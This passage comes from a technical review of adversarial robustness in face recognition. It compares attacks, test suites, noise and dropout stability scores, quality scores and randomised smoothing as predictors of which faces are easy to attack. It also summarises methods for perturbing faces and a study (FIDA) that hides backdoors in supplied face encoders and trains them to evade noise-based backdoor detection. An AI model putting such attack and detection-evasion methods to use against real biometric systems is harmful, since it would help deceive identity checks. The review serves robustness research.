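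They also report that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. A closed-set system picks a name from a fixed list of people it was trained on, while an open-set system compares embeddings with a threshold. The table gives dodging success for an attacker with no knowledge of the system.

| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
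|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, whole image | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Eyeglass frame | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

Open-set systems were more vulnerable to stickers, glasses and masks, which make large changes to a small area. They were less vulnerable to PGD, the only attack of the four that makes small changes across the whole image. Each success rate comes from 100 photographs, so differences of a few points mean little.

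*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) extended such comparisons to nine networks. Its test suite, RobFace, is a fixed collection of altered images for testing a network without attacking it. To build it, Zhang and Sun used one ArcFace network to alter 6,000 pairs of photographs, keeping up to about 100 versions of each. For each type of change, a search program then selected 1,251 to 3,360 images, trying to find a set on which five networks' scores would match their accuracy under direct PGD attacks.

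Across all nine networks, the Pearson correlation between RobFace scores and the results of direct attacks was 0.92 for l-infinity changes and 0.97 for l2 changes. For the other six types of change, such as glasses, masks and lighting, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. RobFace was about 200 times faster than the direct attacks.

The search had used five of those networks, so the other four (Zhang and Sun give the number as three in their text) are a fairer test. The average correlation across them was 0.95, but a correlation of 0.95 across only four points is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly negative to almost 1. The method can also overfit badly. When Zhang and Sun removed a safeguard from the search for images with glasses, the correlation was 1.0 on the five networks used in the search and −0.83 on the rest.

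RobFace correlated much less well with CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from a local Lipschitz constant, at 0.48 and 0.63 for the two pixel norms. Direct attacks correlated with CLEVER even less, so an estimate based on sensitivity can rank networks quite differently from an actual attack. The ranking also depends on the type of change. One network was among the most robust to changes of pose and the least robust to adversarial glasses.

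Other recent work includes newer networks but does little to isolate the effect of the loss. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) includes groups of networks that differ only in loss or only in architecture. However, its attacks always succeeded on the network used to make them, so they cannot show which network has larger minimum budgets. *StyleAT* (2026) covers seven networks, including a vision transformer, and adversarially trains two convolutional ones. It studies attacks that change a face's appearance in meaningful ways, rather than attacks that add faint pixel noise.

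*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition that received four entries for resisting attacks. The organisers used an ArcFace network to make the gradient-based attack images. The winning entry was FaceNet with a slight blur applied to each image. It won even though FaceNet is easy to attack directly. In RobFR, dodging attacks using C&W required the smallest median change against FaceNet of all 15 networks. The blur probably weakened the perturbations, which had also been made using a very different network.

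The winner was also much better at recognising faces in clean images. Its equal error rate, the error rate when false matches and false rejections are equally common, was 4.1%, compared with 12.9% to 39.2% for the other entries. The last-placed entry had used adversarial training, but its error rate was 39.2% even before any attack, so its result provides little evidence about that defence.

### Predicting which networks an attack will transfer to

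In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict transfer without running an attack. They used three image collections and five object classifiers, not face networks. For each collection and each pairing of a network to build the attack on with a network to attack, they placed both networks' feature vectors on a common low-dimensional map. They then measured the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of points, which is large if any point in one set is far from every point in the other.

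This distance had a correlation of −0.56 with the second network's accuracy under an FGSM attack, and a straight line explained 32% of the variation. Dale and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between networks with similar features. But they define a successful attack as one that leaves low accuracy, so the negative correlation means that attacks transferred better between networks with less similar features.

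Accuracy after an attack also depends on accuracy before it. For one pair of networks, the distances on the three collections were 0.09, 0.12 and 0.22, and the accuracies after the attack were 0.89, 0.79 and 0.74. The attack lowered performance by 10%, 11% and 7%, so the largest distance went with the lowest accuracy but the smallest drop. Even if a later study settled the sign of the relationship, the method would rank combinations of networks and collections, and every image in a collection would get the same prediction.

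### Why a trend between networks can reverse within one

A trend between networks can disappear or even reverse among the people on a single network. The invented example below shows the same three people on three networks. Each cell gives the average similarity between a person's own images, and then that person's minimum budget in levels.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
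| Network A | 0.50, 1.5 | 0.60, 1.7 | 0.70, 1.9 | 0.60, 1.7 |
| Network B | 0.60, 1.0 | 0.70, 1.2 | 0.80, 1.4 | 0.70, 1.2 |
| Network C | 0.70, 0.5 | 0.80, 0.7 | 0.90, 0.9 | 0.80, 0.7 |

Within each network, attacks on people with tighter clusters need larger budgets, and the correlation between tightness and budget is exactly 1. Across the networks' averages, the correlation is exactly −1. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that tight clusters make people vulnerable, and would rank the three people in the wrong order on every network. Pooling all nine cells also gives a negative correlation, −0.39.

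This can happen because some causes of vulnerability affect everyone on a network. Network C's architecture might be more sensitive to pixel changes for every face. If adversarial training then multiplied all of network C's budgets by five, the correlation between the averages would become positive (0.74), but the three people would keep the same order.

Within each network, people with higher uniqueness tended to need larger adversarial changes, but this pattern may not hold between networks. FaceNet, for example, had the highest average uniqueness in the tests by Garofalo and colleagues and the smallest median dodging change in RobFR.

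The network comparisons above therefore cannot show which faces are vulnerable. Yang and colleagues found a minimum budget for every pair of photographs, but they published only medians and curves of attack success against budget. Their code is public, so a researcher could rerun the searches, keep the individual budgets and test a predictor within each of the 15 networks.

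## Whether stability under harmless changes predicts attack success

Representation stability is how little an image's embedding moves under harmless changes. The change can be random pixel noise, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), or a natural variation such as a different expression or lighting. Stability varies between photographs on a single network, so it could be used to rank faces, whereas a property of the whole network could not. Measuring stability under noise or dropout requires only repeated forward passes through the network.

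An embedding that barely reacts to harmless changes may still be vulnerable to attack. An attacker looks for the single most damaging direction, whereas random noise averages over all directions, and in an image with tens of thousands of pixel values the two can have very different effects. It still seems reasonable to expect some connection, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) mentions earlier studies that used a network's robustness to random noise as a stand-in for its robustness to attack.

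### Random noise and the worst direction

The embedding's Jacobian *J* determines how far both kinds of change move it. Let *n* be the number of pixel values, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of *J*, from largest to smallest. These are the factors by which the network stretches small changes along a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space. A 512-entry embedding has at most 512 singular values, and small changes in the remaining pixel directions do not move it.

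A random perturbation of l2 length ε spreads its squared length evenly over the *n* directions, so each receives ε²/*n* on average. The network multiplies each share by the square of that direction's singular value. The mean squared movement is therefore ε²(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/*n*. The sum in brackets is the square of the Frobenius norm ‖*J*‖_F, which is also the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of *J*. This gives

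typical movement under random noise ≈ ε ‖*J*‖_F / √*n*

movement in the worst direction ≈ ε σ₁

The worst direction therefore moves the embedding further than noise by a factor of

√*n* σ₁ / ‖*J*‖_F = √(*n*/*k*), where *k* = ‖*J*‖_F² / σ₁²

The stable rank *k* is roughly the number of pixel directions to which the embedding is strongly sensitive. It is 1 if the embedding is sensitive to only one direction and 512 if all the singular values are equal. For a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, *n* is 37,632, so the factor lies between about 8.6 and 194.

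Two images with the same stability under noise can differ more than twentyfold in local sensitivity. Suppose noise moves both embeddings by 0.01 per unit of l2 change, which makes ‖*J*‖_F about 1.94 for each. If one image has a stable rank of 1, its largest singular value is also 1.94. At a threshold of 0.35, a dodging attack that stops this image from matching its own clean copy would need an estimated l2 perturbation of about 0.59, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. If the other image has a stable rank of 512, its largest singular value is 0.086, and the estimated perturbation is about 13.

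Real images probably fall between these extremes. The accuracy of a ranking depends on how much the stable rank varies between images, not on its size. If it were 30 for every face, stability under noise would rank the faces perfectly by local sensitivity. If it ranged from 10 to 40, two faces equally stable under noise could differ in sensitivity by up to a factor of two. A researcher could measure this range on a face network without running any attacks.

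### Measuring noise on the similarity score

The problem of the stable rank disappears when the reference is a different photograph and the experimenter records the similarity score instead of the whole embedding. The score is a single number, so only one direction in pixel space, the gradient ∇*s*, affects it. Noise of length ε gives the score a standard deviation of

ε ‖∇*s*‖₂ / √*n*

An attack of the same length changes *s* by ε‖∇*s*‖₂. The ratio between the two changes is √*n*, or 194, for every image, so the two measures rank images the same way.

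If two images have gradient norms of 0.7 and 0.2, noise of length 0.1 would give their scores standard deviations of about 0.00036 and 0.00010. Software can measure values this small, and their ratio is 3.5, the same ratio an attacker would find. Multiplying each standard deviation by √*n*/ε recovers the gradient norm, and dividing the clean margin by that norm gives the estimated minimum budget. A hundred noisy copies would determine the standard deviation to within about 7%. The method requires precise similarity scores but not access to the network's parameters.

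It works only if the noise is small enough for the score to change linearly. It also measures the l2 norm of the gradient, whereas the budget under an l-infinity limit depends on the l1 norm, and the two norms can rank images differently.

*Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the first limit with an experiment on ArcFace. The researchers added Gaussian noise of fixed length to one image from a matching LFW pair and one from a non-matching pair, making 10,000 noisy versions of each for the top, middle and bottom thirds of the face and for the whole image. Noise in the top third barely changed the similarity scores. Noise in the middle and bottom thirds scattered the scores much more, and their peaks shifted in opposite directions. If similarity had changed linearly with the noise, the peaks would have stayed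 at the clean value, so the noise was probably strong enough for curvature to matter.

Ren and colleagues report the same phenomenon in other pairs. They base a defence on it, projecting each image onto directions where perturbations do little harm. A stability score used as a predictor therefore depends on where the experimenter puts the noise, and two scores are comparable only if the noise was the same.

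### Why counting changed decisions fails

Another way to use noise is to count how often it changes the decision, but this works badly because noise has to be far larger than an attack before it changes anything. If the boundary is locally flat and lies at distance *r*, noise of length ε in *n* dimensions has a component towards the boundary with a standard deviation of only ε/√*n*. For a 112 by 112 crop and noise ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, that component would have to exceed 19 standard deviations to change the decision, and the chance of this is less than one in 10⁸³.

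In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also measured the effect on ordinary image classifiers. For each image on which a simple gradient attack could fool the classifier, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the attack's length and checked whether any changed the label.

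| Images | Share an attack could fool | Of those, share noise could flip at 2 times the length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

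The larger ImageNet pictures were the most robust to noise, as the theory predicts, but attacks still succeeded on nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, training on noisy images did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attacks, and it greatly lowered accuracy.

Noise still flipped more labels than expected if the decision boundary were flat. With 3,072 pixel values and noise ten times as long as the attack perturbation, 2,000 tries at a flat boundary should flip the label of about one CIFAR-10 image in 30,000, but the observed rate was two in five. Part of the reason may be that the attack perturbations were longer than necessary. If they were 1.6 times as long as necessary, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

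Flip counts are hard to use for ranking faces because almost every image ties at zero. Increasing the noise until each image's label changes avoids the ties, and Marro and Lombardi's search with random noise did something close to this. By the same rough conversion as for their attacks, its estimates correspond to a Kendall's tau of 0.49 for digits and 0.75 for small photographs, so noise can rank images fairly well on small classifiers. But a search for changed labels depends on the margin as well as on stability, and a face crop has twelve times as many pixel values as those photographs.

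### Dropout and other quality scores

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only in training, but it can also test how much an embedding depends on particular units. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *SER-FIQ*, turned this into a score for face image quality, meaning how useful an image is for recognition. They pass the same image through the network *m* = 100 times with different units switched off, which produces embeddings *x*₁ to *x*_m. The score is

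*q* = 2 / (1 + e^*D*), where *D* = (2/*m*²) Σ *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs with *i* < *j*, and *d* is the straight-line distance. There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so *D* is almost exactly the average distance between two of the embeddings. If all 100 embeddings are identical, *D* is 0 and the score is 1. An average distance of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.76.

Terhörst and colleagues tested the score on FaceNet and ArcFace by discarding the lowest-scoring images and checking whether recognition errors fell. The score worked best when computed with the same network that did the recognition, and it outperformed six other quality measures in most of the tests, none of which involved attacking images.

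Their score need not predict attack success because it doesn't measure how much pixel changes alter the network's features. To save time, they applied dropout only to the last layers, so the earlier layers run once and produce a fixed list of features for each image. Two photographs with identical features would then get the same score, even if a one-level pixel change altered one photograph's features ten times as much as the other's. The score could be linked to vulnerability only if photographs with fragile features also tend to be sensitive to pixel changes, as blurred or badly lit ones might be.

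*FaceQAN* comes closest to joining the two. Babnik, Peer and Štruc (2022), in *FaceQAN*, start from the assumption that good photographs are hard to attack, and score an image's quality by attacking it gently. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make ten copies of the image and add a little random noise to each, so that the gradient is not zero.
2. Run five steps of BIM on each copy to push its embedding away from the original. The budget is 0.001 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 0.13 levels out of 255.
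3. Compute the cosine similarity of each result to the original embedding. A high average and a small spread give a high score.
4. Multiply by the similarity between the image and its mirror image, which is low for faces turned to one side.

A budget of 0.13 levels is less than a tenth of the median budget a dodging attack on ArcFace needed in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The score thus estimates sensitivity close to the image, using 50 gradient calculations. It is therefore an attack that takes little compute, not an alternative to one, and a study of vulnerability should treat it as part of the baseline.

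Babnik and colleagues tested it only against recognition errors. The table shows results for ArcFace when the system discards up to 20% of the images, starting with the worst-scoring. Each figure is the area under the error curve, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. MagFace trains a network so that the length of its raw output reflects image quality, and PFE trains one to predict how uncertain each embedding is.

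| Quality score | LFW | Frontal and profile photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FaceQAN | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| FaceQAN without the mirror image | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| SER-FIQ | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| MagFace (vector length) | 0.89 | 2.39 |
| PFE (predicted uncertainty) | 0.82 | 2.01 |

The gentle attack alone, shown in the second row, did slightly better than SER-FIQ on the collection with profile views but worse than every other score in the table on LFW. Sensitivity to attack is evidently related to how well a photograph works for recognition, but a good part of FaceQAN's advantage comes from its test of pose.

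Babnik and colleagues computed scores on a CosFace network, and these predicted ArcFace's errors about as well as scores from ArcFace itself. The areas were 0.66 for both on LFW, and 0.96 and 0.98 on the collection with profile views. The score therefore seems to partly reflect a property of the photograph rather than of one network, although the mirror-image term may account for some of the agreement.

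Vector length is more directly connected to attacks than dropout is, because scaling to length one makes images with short raw vectors more sensitive, other things being equal. But pixel changes of the same size can move the raw vector farther for some images than for others, so a shorter vector may not always mean greater sensitivity. A study that already has minimum budgets could test vector length in minutes.

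### Stability under natural changes

The photographs a system compares differ in pose, lighting, age and expression, and a good network should ignore these differences. Leroy and colleagues measured how far networks have learned to ignore them. They first examined 40 attributes in photographs of 1,965 celebrities. In all five networks, attributes that rarely change within one person, such as baldness, affected the distances between people more than attributes that change often, such as a smile. The rank correlation between an attribute's variability within a person and its influence on these distances ranged from −0.57 to −0.66.

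Then they studied how attributes affect the embeddings of a single person. If an image generator gradually changes the lighting on a face, the embedding traces a curve. Let *v*(*e*) be the direction of that curve at the embedding *e*, scaled to length one. The invariance energy of the attribute is the average of

1 − *v*(*e*) · *v*(*e*′)

over pairs of nearby embeddings of the same person. If the change moves all of them in the same direction, the energy is 0, and the network is sensitive to the attribute. If the directions are unrelated, the energy is about 1. The maximum is 2, for directions that are exactly opposite. Leroy and colleagues reason that a network learns to ignore an attribute by crumpling the space, as one might crumple a sheet of paper, so that the attribute no longer has a consistent direction.

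Two checks support this reading. In a small artificial problem with two useful and four useless inputs, the useless inputs had higher energy at every scale. Training ArcFace and AdaFace further on faces that varied in only one attribute raised that attribute's energy more than training on any other attribute did.

The main measurements tested FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace on more than 120,000 generated images of 40 artificial people. All three networks were most invariant to simple properties such as contrast and illumination, and least invariant to head angle and age. FaceNet had the lowest energy for every attribute, so its embeddings respond most consistently to changes in these attributes.

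The energy could not rank faces by vulnerability in its present form. Leroy and colleagues average it over people, and they scale every direction to length one to make attributes with different units comparable. The scaling discards how far the embedding moves, so a face whose embedding moves ten times as far as another's under the same change of lighting can have the same energy. Comparing the energy with local sensitivity would require restoring that distance.

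### Searching for the worst natural change

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, looked for the most damaging natural change instead of an average one. They used StyleGAN, a program that generates a face from a list of 512 numbers. Five known directions in the space of those lists correspond to pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. If δᵢ is the change along direction *i* and εᵢ is the largest change that should keep the person recognisable, an attack must satisfy

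Σ (δᵢ/εᵢ)² ≤ 1

The researchers set the limits by inspecting many generated faces, then ran PGD in this five-dimensional space on 5,000 artificial people. An attack succeeded if the altered face matched someone else among 100,000 people better than its own original. ArcFace still identified 84.9% of the faces correctly, compared with 76.9% for FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace and 71.0% for FaceNet trained on VGGFace2. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70% as the gallery grew from 5,000 people to a million. On all three networks, successful attacks used the largest share of their budget on eyeglasses and the smallest shares on smile and gender.

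By the same reasoning as for pixels, with only five directions the worst change affects a score just √5, or about 2.2, times as much as a typical random change of the same length. A few dozen random variations of pose, age and glasses would therefore give a good idea of how easily such changes could fool the network. They would reveal much less about pixel attacks, which can use thousands of directions that the five attributes don't cover.

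Pérez and colleagues also used the FAB attack to estimate a minimum budget for every face, in units of attribute change. The average was 3.17 for ArcFace, 2.68 for the first FaceNet and 2.44 for the second, where 1 is the limit for keeping the person recognisable. For many faces, these estimates are far above the true minimum. Within a limit of 1, PGD fooled ArcFace on about 755 of the 5,000 faces, but FAB fooled it on only 3. FAB probably did worse because the researchers had it aim at only ten other people per face to save computation.

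Even accurate attribute budgets would be hard to compare between faces. A longer version of the study, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022), warns that using one fixed direction for age can have unpredictable results because it quickly changes several features of a child's face. A face could then have a small budget because the generator altered it more, rather than because the network handles it badly. Neither version compares these budgets with the budgets for pixel attacks on the same faces.

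### What noise can guarantee

Randomised smoothing provides a rigorous connection between random noise and attacks. Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds Gaussian noise to many copies, classifies each, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let *p* be the probability that the original network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. For a decision with two outcomes, such as "match" and "no match", Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an l2 norm below

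σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

If the boundary is flat and lies at distance *r*, only the noise perpendicular to it matters, and that noise has a standard deviation of σ. The noisy copy stays on the right side with probability *p* = Φ(*r*/σ), so the formula σΦ⁻¹(*p*) gives exactly *r*. Cohen and colleagues show that a flat boundary is the worst case, since any other boundary with the same *p* leaves the smoothed system at least as robust. Nobody could therefore prove a larger radius from *p* alone.

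Suppose σ is 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of noisy copies match the reference. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the guaranteed radius is 0.58. For a 112 by 112 colour crop, this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.76 levels out of 255. The noise is much larger, at 64 levels, so it can reveal a boundary that fainter noise almost never reaches. It also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a network smoothed with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49%.

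The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system. The original network could accept 99% of noisy copies and still reject an image that differs from the clean one by a hundredth of a level, because the region it rejects might be a thin sliver that noise almost never enters. Smoothing protects against this because the few noisy copies that land in the sliver are outvoted. A system that decides from a single pass has no such protection, so a high *p* puts no lower limit on its minimum budget.

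*p* is therefore only another stability score when used to rank faces on the original network. Sampling also caps the radius the method can certify. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the cap is about 3.2σ, and every image that matches on all 10,000 copies gets that value.

Pérez and colleagues applied smoothing to attribute changes for 500 artificial people. The average certified radius was 0.67 for ArcFace, 0.58 for the first FaceNet and 0.53 for the second. They found that few faces had guarantees covering the whole range of changes that keep a person recognisable, and concluded that stronger attacks could fool these networks. That conclusion does not follow, because a guarantee is a lower bound and its absence does not show that an attack exists.

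Other researchers have extended smoothing from decisions to embeddings. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) averages an image's embedding over Gaussian noise to make image search more robust. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* proves that if the original embeddings have length one, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ. With σ = 0.25, this is about 3.2, so a margin of 0.35 guarantees a radius of 0.11. On small photographs of birds, computing a guarantee took 0.04 seconds per image when averaging 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds when averaging 100,000.

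The constant is the same for every image, so differences in the guarantees come from the margins of the averaged embeddings, which depend partly on stability. If an image's noisy embeddings have an average similarity of *a* to one another, their mean has a length of √*a*. An image with *a* = 0.64 has a mean of length 0.8, so its similarity to any reference can't exceed 0.8, while a perfectly stable image could reach 1. Unstable images therefore tend to get smaller guarantees in genuine pairs, but for two strangers a shorter mean pulls the similarity towards zero, which can increase the guaranteed margin.

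### When the supplier of the network is hostile

A stability score also assumes that nobody has trained the network to distort the score. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies a facial encoder, a network that turns faces into features for other programs. The attacker has full access to a clean encoder, a collection of face images and a few examples of the desired target, but does not know what the buyer will use the encoder for. The attacker hides a backdoor in the encoder so that faces with a particular trait, such as darkened eyebrows, produce the target's features.

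Some defences look for backdoors by adding noise to an input and measuring how far its features move, because ordinary backdoors make the features unusually stable. To avoid detection, FIDA trains the encoder so that noise moves the features of triggered faces too. When the buyer trained a program to classify race, a backdoor without this training worked on 99.65% of triggered faces before a noise-based defence called SymND filtered the inputs, and on 1.20% after. With the training, it worked on 99.82% both before and after filtering.

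High stability is a sign of danger in these defences but a sign of safety in a predictor of vulnerability. Both readings can be right, because a backdoor and an ordinary face produce stability for different reasons. But the experiment shows that whoever trains a network can change its stability under noise on chosen inputs with almost no effect on its ordinary accuracy. The experiment used small encoders that classified race, emotion and age. Because the attack requires control of the training, the experiment does not show that ordinary pixel attacks defeat stability scores on an honestly trained network.

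*Beyond Decision Boundaries* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the relations between embeddings more directly. The attacker has full access to the network while preparing the attack, then alters both images of every pair without further access, to make the embeddings of matching pairs less similar and those of non-matching pairs more similar. In a test on pairs of ballot marks, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 levels, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 38.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Converted to cosine similarities, the average for matching pairs fell from 0.70 to −0.17, and the average for non-matching pairs rose from 0.04 to 0.23.

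The network had separated the two kinds of pair very well before the attack, so a wide average gap between clean scores did not protect it. In a separate test, randomly transforming the altered images, which could disrupt a delicate pattern, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 48.0%. Zhao and colleagues got similar results on signatures but did not test faces. They also report averages over pairs, which don't show whether the pairs that were most stable before the attack resisted it longest.

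### The direct test

A direct test would measure the stability of clean faces and check whether it predicts each face's minimum budget. No published study appears to have done this, whether with noise, dropout, quality scores or vector length. FaceQAN assumes that stability and budget are linked. Garofalo and colleagues found a correlation between own-cluster spread and dodging budgets, which supports the link indirectly because spread reflects how far natural changes move an embedding.

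A researcher could easily test this by computing four numbers that need no gradients for several hundred pairs of aligned photographs: the movement of the embedding under noise, the standard deviation of the similarity score under the same noise, the dropout score, and the length of the raw vector. They would then run a strong attack to find the minimum budget for each pair. With 500 pairs from different people, the 95% margin of error on Kendall's tau between each number and the minimum budget would be roughly 0.06.

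For l2 attacks, the theory predicts that dividing the clean margin by the standard deviation of the score under noise should rank pairs almost as well as dividing it by the gradient norm, because that standard deviation estimates the norm. The movement of the whole embedding should do worse, and the size of the gap would show how widely the stable rank varies between faces. Dropout's performance is the hardest to predict, since nothing in its formula depends on how the features respond to pixels. Repeating the analysis within groups of equally sharp, frontal photographs would show whether any of the four measures captures more than image quality.
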